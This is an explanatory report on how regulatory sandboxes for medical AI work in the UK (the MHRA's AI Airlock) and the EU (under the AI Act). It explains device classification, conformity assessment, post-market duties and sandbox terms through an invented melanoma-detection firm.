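# Regulatory sandboxes for AI in healthcare: how they work in the UK and the EU, and whether they help developers comply

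## What a regulatory sandbox is, and what rules medical AI must meet

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited scheme in which a developer works on or tests a new product under a regulator's supervision. Financial regulators used the term first, and regulators of health products and of AI have since adopted it. In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has run a sandbox for medical AI, the AI Airlock, since April 2024. In the European Union, the AI Act, a 2024 law that covers AI in almost every sector, requires member states to have AI sandboxes running by 2 August 2027.

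Both schemes respond to a mismatch between medical device law, which was developed for products that stay the same after they leave the factory, and AI software, which may change with every update and perform differently from one hospital to the next. Developers must comply with that law with or without a sandbox, so a sandbox's usefulness depends on how demanding the ordinary route is and which of its requirements are unclear.

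### From finance to medicine

In 2015 the Treasury asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, whether a sandbox was feasible. The FCA replied with *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), which proposed a "safe space" where businesses could test new products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences".

The idea of a regulatory sandbox came partly from medicine. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, traces it to Sir Mark Walport, then the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, who had clinical trials of new drugs in mind. As part of its economic case, the FCA cited research on the medical technology industry for the estimate that regulatory uncertainty can lengthen time to market by about a third, at a cost of about 8% of a product's lifetime revenue. These figures are more direct evidence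 for medical device makers than for financial firms, but they don't show whether a sandbox would reduce the delays or lost revenue.

The FCA opened its regulatory sandbox in June 2016 and supported 50 firms from 146 applications in the first two rounds, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*. Singapore, Australia and Bahrain soon followed, and by the early 2020s more than 70 jurisdictions had some kind of sandbox (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025, *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*).

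Ahern points out that financial regulators set up sandboxes because new products fitted badly into old rules, whereas the EU put sandboxes into its new AI law from the start, to help developers cope with that law. The AI Airlock is more like the financial schemes, since the MHRA is applying 2002 regulations to products that nobody had in mind at the time.

### Relief, advice and test beds

The schemes called "sandboxes" differ in what they offer developers. Some temporarily relax the rules. The FCA planned to give new firms a restricted authorisation that covered only testing, with requirements tailored to it. For firms that were already authorised, it could waive a particular rule, or promise by letter not to take enforcement action over the test if the firm kept to the agreed conditions. But the FCA could not waive EU legislation, and its letter did not protect the firm against claims from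 its customers.

In an advisory sandbox the rules stay in force, and the regulator helps the developer work out what they mean for its product. The FCA offered this too, as individual guidance that a firm could safely rely on. The AI Act's sandboxes are mainly advisory. Participants get some defined protections, notably against fines, but Ahern stresses that authorities cannot relax the legal rules for them, and that taking part creates no presumption of conformity (a legal assumption that the product meets the requirements). Buscemi and colleagues think the Act lets authorities grant temporary exemptions from duties such as record-keeping, but they call this reading provisional, and a developer would be unwise to plan around it. The AI Airlock is also advisory, and focuses mainly on what the MHRA itself can learn.

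A technical test bed supplies data, computing power or evaluation tools, and it need not involve a regulator. The FCA outlined an early version, a "virtual sandbox" in which firms would try out products on public or pooled data without entering the market. Buscemi and colleagues distinguish such facilities from regulatory sandboxes because the facilities are outside the formal legal framework. A test bed can show the maker of a cancer-detection tool how many cancers the tool misses, but nobody there has the authority to tell the maker whether that number is low enough. Some schemes combine the two, offering supervised legal advice alongside structured testing.

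### One firm's route to the British market

Suppose a firm of ten people has built software that reads a photograph of a mole and scores the chance of melanoma, a skin cancer that can kill if found late. A GP would use the score to decide which patients to send to a dermatologist. The product is invented, but the NHS already uses AI to spot skin cancers, according to the UK government's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The firm's size is also typical, as the European Commission estimates that small and medium-sized enterprises make up around 90% of Europe's medical technology companies, and that most of these employ fewer than 50 people.

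The Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which carry over older EU directives, govern medical devices in Great Britain. Whether they apply to the software depends on its intended purpose, meaning the maker's statement of what the product is for. If the firm sells the software as a way to store and enlarge photographs for the patient's record, it is probably not a medical device. If the firm states that the same software estimates the chance of melanoma, it is a device, because AI with an intended medical purpose falls under the 2002 Regulations (MHRA, *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*, 2026).

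The statement of intended purpose is easy to write for a product that does one thing, but harder to keep true as the product changes. The firm might add a language model that drafts a note for the GP, and the model might start to make treatment suggestions that nobody at the firm planned or tested. The MHRA lists defining and maintaining the intended purpose of evolving systems among the points on which makers and regulators are uncertain.

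Devices then fall into risk classes, from Class I (the lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to Class III. With few exceptions, makers of Class I devices declare for themselves that their products meet the law. An Approved Body, an independent organisation with official authority, must assess devices in every higher class. Under the old directive rules that Great Britain kept, software that allows direct diagnosis is in Class IIa and most other software is in Class I.

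The skin firm's first expensive doubt is which class its product belongs in. It could argue that the GP makes the decision and that its score is only an aid, which would put the product in Class I and spare the firm an outside assessment. A cautious adviser would reply that a melanoma score is effectively a diagnosis. The evidence suggests that many firms take the first view. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body that advises the MHRA, found that makers self-declare many AI devices as Class I, according to the health technology news outlet HTN. The trade association techUK has the opposite complaint, that low-risk and general-purpose software gets regulated as a medical device. Both can be right, because unclear boundaries let some firms classify their products too low and bring other firms' software under the rules unnecessarily.

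If the tool is in Class IIa or above, the firm must go through conformity assessment, in which it shows before sale that the device meets the legal requirements. The Approved Body examines the firm's quality management system (its documented way of designing, testing and correcting the product) and its technical file, which holds the design, risk analysis, software tests and clinical evidence.

The 2002 Regulations set no minimum accuracy for the tool, so the firm must argue that its benefit outweighs its risk. In an invented example, 10,000 patients show a GP a worrying mole, and 100 of them have melanoma. The tool catches 95% of the melanomas and correctly clears 80% of the harmless moles. It therefore finds 95 cancers and misses 5, but it also flags 1,980 people without melanoma, so only about one flagged patient in 22 has the disease. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on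 what GPs achieve without the tool and on how many extra referrals the local clinic can absorb. Results may also change outside the study, where cameras, lighting and the mix of skin tones may differ. The MHRA lists this as another open problem, because testing before sale may not reproduce real conditions.

A device that passes can carry the UKCA mark, the British mark of conformity. Great Britain also accepts devices with the EU's CE mark. According to the UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), that recognition lasts until June 2030, and the government consulted from February to April 2026 on extending it indefinitely. EU device rules apply in Northern Ireland, so a UKCA mark alone is not enough to sell there. A ten-person firm that plans to sell across Europe therefore has good reason to pay for the EU assessment and skip the British one.

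### After the sale

After approval, the firm must still monitor its device's safety and performance in use and report serious incidents, a duty called post-market surveillance (PMS). Great Britain tightened these rules in June 2025, and the MHRA's *2025 in MedTech* (2025) credits them with a rise in reports from manufacturers. The agency takes the rise as a sign that the rules are working. That is plausible, but a count of reports alone can't show whether reporting improved or devices had more faults. For the skin tool, the hard part is getting the information, because the firm learns that its software missed a melanoma only if somebody connects the earlier score with a later biopsy result, which is held in a hospital's records.

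The firm will also want to retrain its model as new photographs come in. A large enough change to an approved device, known as a significant change, requires notification or a new assessment, but the MHRA concedes that makers lack clear thresholds for which updates matter to regulators. One remedy is a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), agreed at approval, which sets out the changes the maker may later make without a new assessment and the evidence required for them. The skin firm's plan might allow retraining every three months on images from the same types of camera, provided that each new version still catches at least 95% of the melanomas in a fixed test set and does no worse on any skin tone.

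In May, MHRA (2026) published the draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026 for comment. The draft includes PCCPs, and an Approved Body would have to approve the plan before the maker could use it, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026). The law firm expected adoption in December 2026 and entry into force in June 2027, subject to Parliament. The draft also revises the risk classes, but critics mentioned in Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* see a gap in how it classifies software, so it may not settle the skin firm's doubt about Class I.

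The UK rules are set to change further, so a firm that starts work now cannot be sure which rules will be in force when it finishes. The National Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, and the government accepted all 44 on 6 October in its *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Ministers have also tabled amendments to the Health Bill that prepare for a licensing regime for devices, according to Healthcare Today's *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled* (2026).

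### The same firm in the European Union

The EU replaced its directives with two regulations in 2017, the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR). The IVDR covers products that examine samples taken from the body, such as software that analyses tissue slides. The skin tool analyses photographs of living patients, so it comes under the MDR. Much as in Great Britain, the developer defines the product's intended purpose, determines its risk class, gathers evidence and monitors the product after sale. The independent assessor is called a notified body.

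The two systems classify the product differently. Under Rule 11 of the MDR, which covers software, anything that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in Class IIa at least. It moves up to IIb if those decisions could lead to serious deterioration in health or to surgery, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A false alarm from the skin tool may lead to surgery on a harmless mole, and a missed melanoma may kill the patient. The firm will therefore struggle to defend anything below IIb, and a notified body could well insist on III. So a product that might reach British patients on the firm's own declaration faces close outside scrutiny in the EU.

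Getting a notified body's attention has itself been a problem. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) describes new EU rules on quotations and timelines that will cover contracts signed from 25 February 2027, but notified bodies have questioned whether they have enough staff to comply.

The AI Act applies in addition to device law. An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an independent assessment before sale. Those laws include the MDR and IVDR, and the skin tool's device class requires such an assessment, so the tool is high-risk. Its maker must therefore run a risk management system covering health, safety and fundamental rights. The maker must also control the quality of its training data, check that data for bias, and keep technical documentation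 and automatic logs. It must give users clear instructions, make human oversight possible, and show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. The device rules already cover some of these requirements. Fundamental rights are the newer element, and Ahern notes that giving them equal weight with product safety makes the risk management system considerably harder to build.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, delayed their start for AI in products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The earlier date of 2 December 2027 applies to stand-alone high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, not to ordinary medical devices.

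The amended Act also protects products that are already on sale. If the firm lawfully sells a single unit before 2 August 2028, it can go on selling that type and model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. This discourages AI developers from making the kind of improvements that retraining is meant to bring. Makers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The skin firm would need advice on whether a public hospital counts as a public authority.

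The firm will not need two approvals, because under the amended Article 43 the notified body that checks the device under the MDR checks the AI Act's requirements in the same procedure. Notified bodies that already assess devices may assess AI under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence*, a statement from the notified bodies' association, had warned that a new designation might be unavoidable. A queue for designation in 2028 would come just as device makers were trying to get their products assessed.

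Smaller firms may submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept, and their quality management system may be proportionate to their size. The Commission must also specify, by 2 August 2027, which AI Act duties can be reduced where device law already gives equal protection. Guidelines on combining the two sets of paperwork are due by 1 August 2027.

Even this may change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different list in the AI Act, so that the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them by default. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains the mechanism. The July amendment moved machinery to that list but left medical devices where they were. The proposal is still pending, and the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according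 to Council of the EU (2026) papers. The ten-person firm must decide now whether to spend money preparing for duties that lawmakers may remove before they take effect. The safest spending is on work that device law requires anyway, such as clinical evidence and a sound record of where the training images came from.

### What "governance expectations" covers

The "governance expectations" that developers speak of meeting include more than the law. Regulators can enforce legal requirements, while technical standards are voluntary and explain how to meet the law. Examples include ISO 14971 on risk management for medical devices and IEC 62304 on the life cycle of medical software. In the EU, a maker that follows a harmonised standard (one that the EU has formally recognised) is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Standards for the AI Act are late, and EU lawmakers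 gave that delay as a main reason for postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

Guidance is the regulator's published view of what the law means. It does not bind a court, but an assessor will usually expect a firm to follow it or explain why it hasn't. Much of the skin firm's uncertainty in Great Britain comes from a shortage of guidance. After the Airlock's second phase, the MHRA recommended issuing new guidance on PCCPs and updating its guidance on intended purpose.

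Finally, developers must meet the demands of the hospitals and health services that buy their products. In England, an NHS buyer will normally ask for answers to the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which cover matters such as clinical safety, data protection and cyber security, and a hospital may want to run a trial on its own patients before it signs. A mark of conformity does not meet any of these demands by itself. techUK has called for an end to duplication within the NHS, where a firm may have to prove the same thing to several organisations. Not all of these demands call for new law, and the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Call for Evidence Summary of Findings* suggests that governance, oversight or training might address some of the concerns better than national regulation would. A device regulator's sandbox can also give the skin firm only limited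 help, because the MHRA can explain the 2002 Regulations and improve its own guidance, but the hospital decides whether to buy.

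## How the UK's AI Airlock selects and tests products

The AI Airlock takes in a few medical AI products at a time. Over roughly six months, the MHRA and each developer study a problem that the device rules raise for that kind of product, and the MHRA then publishes what they learned. Developers pay no fee. Four products completed the pilot between April 2024 and March 2025, and seven took part in a second phase that finished in spring 2026. A third phase opened for applications in October 2026.

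### Earlier health sandboxes

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) mentions two earlier sandboxes in British healthcare. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health and care providers in England, used a sandbox to study machine learning in diagnostic services and reported on it in 2020. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, offers a sandbox for products that use personal data in new ways.

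Each of these regulators could deal only with its own area of law. The ICO could have told the invented ten-person firm with the melanoma tool how to handle patients' photographs lawfully, and the CQC could have told a clinic what inspectors would expect if it used the tool. Neither could have told the firm whether a melanoma score belongs in Class I, because the MHRA is responsible for the 2002 Regulations, which cover that question. Both regulators now sit on the Airlock's expert committee, and the ICO offers data protection advice to applicants who ask for it.

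### Who gets in

The second phase began with a webinar on 19 June 2025. Applications opened on 23 June and closed on 14 July. The pilot had allowed only two weeks for applications, and the MHRA suspects that this kept out some large companies and universities, which need longer to get internal approval.

Under the MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 application* guidance, a product had to use AI or machine learning and be a medical device under the 2002 Regulations, or be on the way to becoming one. The applicant had to be a legal entity with the right to market the product in the UK. The product also had to have the potential to benefit an identifiable group of patients, be innovative, present a regulatory challenge and be ready for a trial.

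Unlike the usual approval process, the AI Airlock looks for products that pose a regulatory challenge, because the regulator would learn little from one that fits the rules neatly. On the MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2* application form, developers chose from 22 problem areas, including risk classification, cyber security and decommissioning, and explained their difficulty in up to 2,000 characters. They also had to say whether they had tried to get the product regulated before, or had given up because the rules were too complex.

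To be ready for a trial, a firm needed a plan, people to carry it out, a quality management system and access to data. The product could be at almost any stage, from a concept to a device on sale for more than three years.

In the pilot, two members of the Airlock team read each application independently. An application went forward if both thought it met the criteria and was rejected if both thought it didn't. The team discussed the rest. Reviewers also considered whether the applicant had its own data and test environment, and how much staff time each side could spare. The team shortlisted nine of about 40 applications, interviewed the applicants and chose five. One of the five later went into administration, a British insolvency procedure, and withdrew.

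For phase 2, the MHRA used much the same procedure on 51 applications. It screened them in July and August and invited the shortlisted developers to present their proposals at interview. The programme's Governance Board approved the final choice in September.

The MHRA chose the cohort as a portfolio, meaning a set of products that would teach it as much as possible between them. A strong application could therefore lose to one that fitted the set better. The call had mentioned up to four places, but the MHRA took seven participants by running two tiers. Three went through testing in several settings, and the other four took part only in workshops. It grouped them around three problems that the pilot had left unresolved:

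- how to define and maintain the intended purpose of a product that keeps gaining functions
- how to monitor and update a device after approval
- how to measure the performance of AI that works as an IVD.

These themes reflected the regulator's priorities more than the applicants'. Applicants most often chose the interaction between people and AI (13% of their selections), but the MHRA did not make it one of the three themes. In the pilot, the most common worry was whether a product counted as a medical device. Three of the four firms that completed the pilot had wanted to explore that question, but the Airlock team set it aside because time was short and other regulators were looking at it. The question came up again in phase 2, when Numan, a firm with an AI system for weight-loss patients, wanted to know which features or claims would turn wellness support into a regulated device.

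### Terms and oversight

The MHRA sent offer letters, started onboarding in early October and held a kick-off event on 16 October, where participants and experts began developing ideas for tests.

Joining creates few legal obligations. Pilot participants signed terms of engagement that were not legally binding, so a firm could leave, and it would have had little basis for suing the MHRA if it failed to deliver a workshop or an answer. For phase 2, the MHRA planned agreements on confidentiality and commitment, and reserved the right to remove a firm at any time if it could no longer meet the commitment and eligibility requirements. In the pilot, members of the board and the expert committee signed confidentiality agreements and declared their interests. This matters to a small firm showing an unfinished product to outsiders, some of whom work in the same industry.

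Each pilot firm dealt mainly with its own case manager at the MHRA. The firm and the Airlock team met at least weekly while they worked on the test plan, and the case manager passed progress reports and technical questions up to the committee and the board. In phase 2, the MHRA described the Airlock staff as a delivery team, which manages the timetable and stakeholder relations, and a regulatory technical team, which advises on the rules, the tests and how to interpret the results.

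The expert committee's role is to advise and challenge. Its members come from the Approved Bodies, the NHS, the CQC, the ICO, the Health Research Authority, universities, the AI field and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses whether the NHS should use new treatments and technologies. The committee was called the Supervisory Committee during the pilot, but the MHRA renamed it the AI Airlock Committee of Experts because the old title was misleading about its role.

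The Governance Board oversees the programme. According to the MHRA, its chairman is Sir Andrew Goddard, a consultant gastroenterologist at Royal Derby Hospital, and its members come from the MHRA, government, clinical practice, academia and industry. The board ratifies the cohort and deals with risks and questions that the project teams cannot settle.

Through their association, Team AB, the Approved Bodies helped choose which regulatory documents to examine, and firms can learn from them how an assessor is likely to read the rules. But an Approved Body may later have to assess one of these products, and must be free to reject it. One stakeholder told the pilot's evaluators that the committee and the Airlock team had served as a "firewall" between the stakeholder's side and the companies, which had protected its independence.

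### From a regulatory problem to a test plan

Work on each product starts with a situation assessment, in which the MHRA and the developer review what the product does and identify the regulatory problem. One phase 2 participant, Tortus AI, makes software that listens to medical consultations and writes the notes. Transcribing speech is documentation, but suggesting a diagnostic code starts to influence the clinical decision. The project therefore set out to define the point at which the product moves from documentation to influencing decisions, and when that should trigger a new classification.

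The next step is a regulatory gap analysis, a search for places where legislation, standards or guidance are ambiguous, incomplete, outdated or badly suited to AI. In the pilot, the teams broke each problem into smaller questions and collected 30 to 40 documents per project. They read five to ten of these closely, extracted the relevant clauses and compared them with what an AI device would need. For a project on hallucinations (confident but false statements by a language model), the team found 31 documents and studied the 2002 Regulations and five technical standards in depth.

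The MHRA acknowledges that this method was pragmatic rather than systematic, and that it may have missed relevant material by reading only some of the documents. It also calls anything that could be improved a "gap", so the gaps it reports range from loopholes in legislation to clumsy wording in a guidance note. Their number is therefore a poor measure of how badly the law fits AI.

The MHRA and the developer then write a test plan together, setting out hypotheses, objectives, methods, a timetable and expected risks. This took some pilot participants longer than they had expected. Phase 2 teams drew up their plans in November and December 2025, and a few were still working on them in January.

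### Three places to test

One of the Airlock's three test environments, the simulation environment, is a meeting of experts. The MHRA held three simulation workshops in February 2026, one for each problem area, with the PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank, as joint facilitator. The experts included NHS clinicians, patient and public representatives, regulators, Approved Bodies, academics and the products' developers. They first worked through questions and scenarios at tables, then moved to separate rooms to discuss individual products.

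A workshop suits a product that is still a concept, or a problem that is mostly about how to interpret a rule. The skin firm could use one to put its case for Class I to people who might disagree. In the pilot, the MHRA had staff take notes instead of recording the sessions, so that people would speak freely. It treats the workshop findings as exploratory because it had no structured method for analysing them.

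Testing in the virtual environment is closer to ordinary software testing. The developer runs the AI on real or synthetic data away from any clinic, and the team examines its accuracy, reliability and reasoning. In the pilot, for example, the firm AutoMedica tested its clinical guidelines assistant with 436 medical questions. The skin firm might run its tool on several thousand photographs with known biopsy results and compare the share of melanomas it misses on light and dark skin. This resembles the technical test beds described earlier, except that a regulator has helped to define the question.

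In the Airlock's "real-world environment", the developer places the product where it would eventually be used, such as a hospital, but its output does not affect patients' care. The MHRA told phase 2 applicants that this meant using the AI alongside doctors and real patient data, without letting its output decide anything. The agency's report on that phase defined the term more narrowly, as the use of retrospective data (records of past cases) or synthetic data. During the pilot, the firm Newton's Tree recruited hospital staff in Glasgow and Leeds to read chest X-rays with AI suggestions, in sessions held for its study.

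The skin firm could do something similar with last year's photographs from a dermatology clinic. The patients would already have their diagnoses, so a wrong score from the tool would not affect their care. For this reason, the MHRA does not count real-world testing in the Airlock as a clinical investigation, a formal study of a device in patients that the maker must tell the MHRA about.

Testing without patients is safer and quicker to set up, but it limits the evidence a test can produce. Tests on old photographs can measure how many melanomas the tool misses, but not whether a GP, after seeing a low score, would decide not to refer a patient who has cancer. They also can't show whether patients do better when their GP has the tool. A maker that needs such evidence for approval has to obtain it outside the Airlock.

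Phase 2 testing started at different times between December 2025 and January 2026. The three participants with the full programme finished their testing and analysis in April and May, and all seven prepared case study reports. MHRA staff compared the reports with the workshop results and the gap analysis to identify recurring findings, and published the programme report in June.

The MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot call for applications* (2024) told developers to expect to finish testing within six months and described that as in line with emerging global best practice. By the end of phase 2, the Airlock's technical experts thought six to twelve months would be more appropriate.

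### What a participant does not get

Completing the Airlock does not mean a product is approved. The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) describes the scheme as "not a route to market". After leaving the Airlock, the skin firm would still have to settle its product's risk class, assemble a technical file and, if the product were in Class IIa or above, pass an Approved Body's assessment, with no priority in the queue.

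Participants don't get a waiver from device requirements. Business Quarter's *MHRA opens mental health AI testing programme* (2026) confirms this for the newest branch of the scheme, and adds that taking part does not establish that a product works or guarantee that the NHS will adopt it. The lack of a waiver matters less than it would in finance. Firms in the FCA's sandbox could test products on real consumers, which could bring them up against rules written for full commercial operation. Airlock participants do not sell anything or treat anyone as part of the tests, so they have little need for a waiver.

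The MHRA also does not give an official verdict on the product. In the pilot, it did not review technical files, several of which did not exist yet. It had no access to the test datasets, so it couldn't check whether they would qualify as clinical data under the 2002 Regulations. It considered this appropriate for a scheme meant to find regulatory problems. The case study on Philips, a pilot participant, includes a disclaimer that the results do not imply a deficiency in the product or any new requirement for the company.

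The published reports are not formal guidance, so other manufacturers can learn from them but cannot rely on them as the regulator's position. A participant can reuse its own test data in its technical file, but the Approved Body would have to make its own assessment of that data. The firm also gains expert advice, a tailored test plan and a better understanding of the rules. The MHRA says only that taking part "may benefit" later routes to market.

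### Why the MHRA chose this design

Approved Bodies carry out conformity assessment in Great Britain, so the MHRA has no ordinary approval of its own to speed up. It can, however, change its guidance and propose changes to the regulations. The AI Airlock pilot therefore focused on the rules for Great Britain, where the MHRA thought it could act quickly, which makes it less useful to a firm whose main worry is the EU's Rule 11.

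Keeping the scheme separate from the market also lets the MHRA study products without putting patients at risk, and accept ones that are far from ready for assessment. It probably makes conversations franker too, because developers can show where their models fail without damaging an application, and officials can think aloud without committing the agency. One pilot participant complained that regulators tend to paraphrase the law in their guidance, and liked that in the Airlock "we can actually venture into the grey".

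The drawback is that much of the benefit goes to others. A firm spends months of staff time on a regulatory problem, but if the MHRA then issues better guidance, its competitors can use it too. The firm itself benefits from what it learns and from completing any testing it would have had to do anyway.

A more serious criticism is that applicants for virtual or real-world testing had to arrange access to their own data and test environment. The MHRA also expected participants to pay for their own studies. The skin firm would have to find thousands of photographs with biopsy results and a clinic willing to host a test before the Airlock could help. Getting data and a clinical partner is among the hardest things a small medical AI firm has to do, so the requirement favours firms that have already done so. The pilot's evaluators noted that participants were already well advanced in their thinking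 and their ability to tackle a regulatory problem.

In the MHRA's defence, a six-month project could easily run out of time waiting for a hospital to release data. The budget is also small, now £1.2 million a year, or about £170,000 for each of seven participants even if the MHRA spent nothing on its own staff. The workshop-only places help somewhat because firms can take them without having any data, but those firms get opinions about their products and no new measurements of how well they work. The MHRA says it will explore better testing environments in phase 3, but it has not promised to supply the data.

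### The third phase

The first two phases depended on yearly budgets. In April 2026 the MHRA announced £3.6 million from the Department of Health and Social Care over the three years to 2029, and said this would allow longer and more ambitious tests. It opened the call for applications on 6 October, the day the government accepted the National Commission's recommendations.

The first wave focuses on post-market surveillance and on overseeing devices throughout their working lives. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* programme page, the phase is open to a broader range of candidates proposing solutions, including academics and developers of related products as well as device manufacturers. Applicants in earlier phases had to hold the right to market their own device.

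The change makes sense for this subject because a manufacturer can't monitor a device alone. For example, the best way to link the skin tool's scores to hospital biopsy results might come from a university or a company that sells monitoring software. The pilot had already included Newton's Tree, whose product monitors other companies' AI devices.

In *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the MHRA promised to select the first innovators in November 2026. After the mental health scheme opened on 23 November, the main programme was still inviting applications and had named no participants.

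That scheme, the AI in Mental Health Airlock, is a joint project with NICE and part of a digital mental health programme that began in 2023 with funding from Wellcome, a health research charity. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research suggesting that 37% of adults have turned to an AI chatbot for help with their mental health or wellbeing. Device law covers such a chatbot only if it has a medical purpose, which makes intended purpose an urgent question. The sandbox will bring together developers, clinicians, regulators and people who have experienced mental health problems. Applications close on 22 January 2027.

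NICE's involvement brings in the evidence that the NHS wants before it uses a product. The Airlock had largely left this evidence out, and it may differ from what device law requires. NICE is taking part through its HTA Lab, which develops new ways of evaluating health technologies without affecting NICE's live evaluations. A developer might therefore find out early which outcomes both NICE and the MHRA want and measure them in a single study, although neither has promised to accept the result.

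The MHRA has also begun work on testing in everyday care. In September 2026 it partnered with Manchester University NHS Trust, and their first programme is the Manchester Sandbox (Healthcare Today, *MHRA partners with Manchester NHS on health innovation sandbox*, 2026). The trust will deploy new technologies, including AI tools, in local NHS services and gather evidence on how they perform with patients and clinicians. One of the first is likely to be an AI tool that identifies patients at higher risk of complications from long-term conditions.

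This could answer questions that the Airlock's tests on past or synthetic data cannot, such as whether clinicians act on a warning and whether patients benefit. But a tool in daily use can also influence treatment, a risk that the Airlock avoids. Device law applies to such tools, so a product will presumably need a mark of conformity or a notified clinical investigation before daily use. The MHRA plans to invite device developers to express interest in the programme's next phase.

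## How AI sandboxes work under EU law

The AI Act is the legal basis for the EU's sandboxes. Under it, a developer can expect a decision on its application within three months, a written report at the end and protection from certain fines. A national authority cannot drop these even if its budget is short. The MHRA, by contrast, runs the UK's AI Airlock as a programme and can change its terms from one phase to the next.

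Most of the rules are in Articles 57 to 62. Lawmakers amended several of them in July 2026, and the Commission added common rules for all the sandboxes in November. Older descriptions of the scheme are therefore wrong on some points, including the deadline for setting up the sandboxes.

### A sandbox in every member state

Each member state must have at least one AI sandbox operating at national level, according to the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*. The original deadline was 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 August 2027. The regulation took effect six days before the original deadline.

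A government can set up a sandbox jointly with other countries, or join an existing one that covers its own firms equally well. It can also add regional or sector-specific sandboxes, including one only for health products. No country has to open a health sandbox, though, so the hypothetical ten-person firm with the melanoma tool may end up in a general sandbox with makers of recruitment and credit-scoring software.

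The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, open a sandbox at EU level. That sandbox can admit only systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The skin firm's image software does not qualify. A medical chatbot from a large model developer comes closer, but the amended Act leaves some systems with national authorities where a sector has its own supervisor. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) may open a separate sandbox for the EU's own institutions. Makers of medical AI will nearly always have to apply to a national sandbox.

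In mid-2025, only Spain had a working AI sandbox, according to a count by Ahern that Marcelin reports in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a European Parliament research note from April 2026. Spain's sandbox had opened that year with 12 high-risk systems. Five other countries were building one, four had announced one, and 16 had not made any plans public, which accounts for 26 of the 27 members. The count is more than a year old, and some of the five sandboxes being built may have opened since. Even so, most of what can be said about the EU scheme as a whole still comes from its legal text.

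### Getting in

Any developer that meets the criteria may apply, alone or with partners, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*. A partner can be a "deployer", the Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system, such as a hospital. The skin firm could apply with a dermatology clinic, which would give it a partner with photographs and biopsy results before the project starts.

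The European Commission had to write common rules so that each of the 27 member states would not create its own procedure. It circulated a draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), in December 2025, and EDPS (2026) sent formal comments in March 2026. The final version, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 11 November 2026. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), a page from a Norwegian service that follows EU legislation, reproduces its recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain a law and guide its interpretation but do not create duties of their own.

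According to the recitals, an authority should consider how difficult the applicant's problem is, how much others could learn from it, what the public would gain, how new the system is and how mature the proposal is. A developer's lack of a testing environment can count in its favour. The MHRA, by contrast, expected Airlock applicants to arrange their own.

Under the recitals, the novelty can be in how a firm meets a legal requirement rather than in its algorithm. Software that sorts photographs of moles is no longer new, so the skin firm might do better to apply with a new method of checking its tool on dark skin than with the tool itself.

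Authorities may consider their own capacity when selecting applicants, and may focus on particular sectors for a time. Rejected applicants can appeal, and they have the right to be heard, to see their file and to learn the reasons for the decision.

SMEs take part free of charge. The authority may recover exceptional costs, though it should warn the firm beforehand. Larger companies may have to pay the actual cost of the service.

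Article 62 also gives priority over larger applicants to SMEs that meet the same criteria and have a registered office or branch in the EU. SMEs can have up to 250 staff, so the ten-person firm shares its priority with companies up to 25 times its size. If it had no branch in the EU, it could still apply as a British firm planning to sell there, but without priority. Article 62 also offers small firms help outside the sandbox, including training, a channel for questions and conformity assessment fees that take account of their size.

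### The plan, the supervision and the power to stop

Before any work starts, the developer and the authority agree a sandbox plan, which sets out the project's objectives, conditions, timetable, methods and requirements. The skin firm's plan might commit it to testing the tool on 5,000 old photographs, reporting missed melanomas separately for light and dark skin, and drafting instructions on when a GP should disregard the score. The Act sets no fixed time limit, but the period must suit the project's size and complexity, and the authority can extend it.

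During the project, the authority explains what the Act requires and looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the skin tool misses more melanomas on dark skin, that is a safety and performance issue under device law and may also be discrimination under the AI Act.

According to a recital of the AI Act included in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57 AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, supervision should cover when a change becomes a "substantial modification" that may require a new conformity assessment. The skin firm wants to retrain its model every few months, so it could use the sandbox to ask which kinds of retraining would require a new assessment by the notified body. That may be the most valuable question it could bring, because the firm will face it with every new version.

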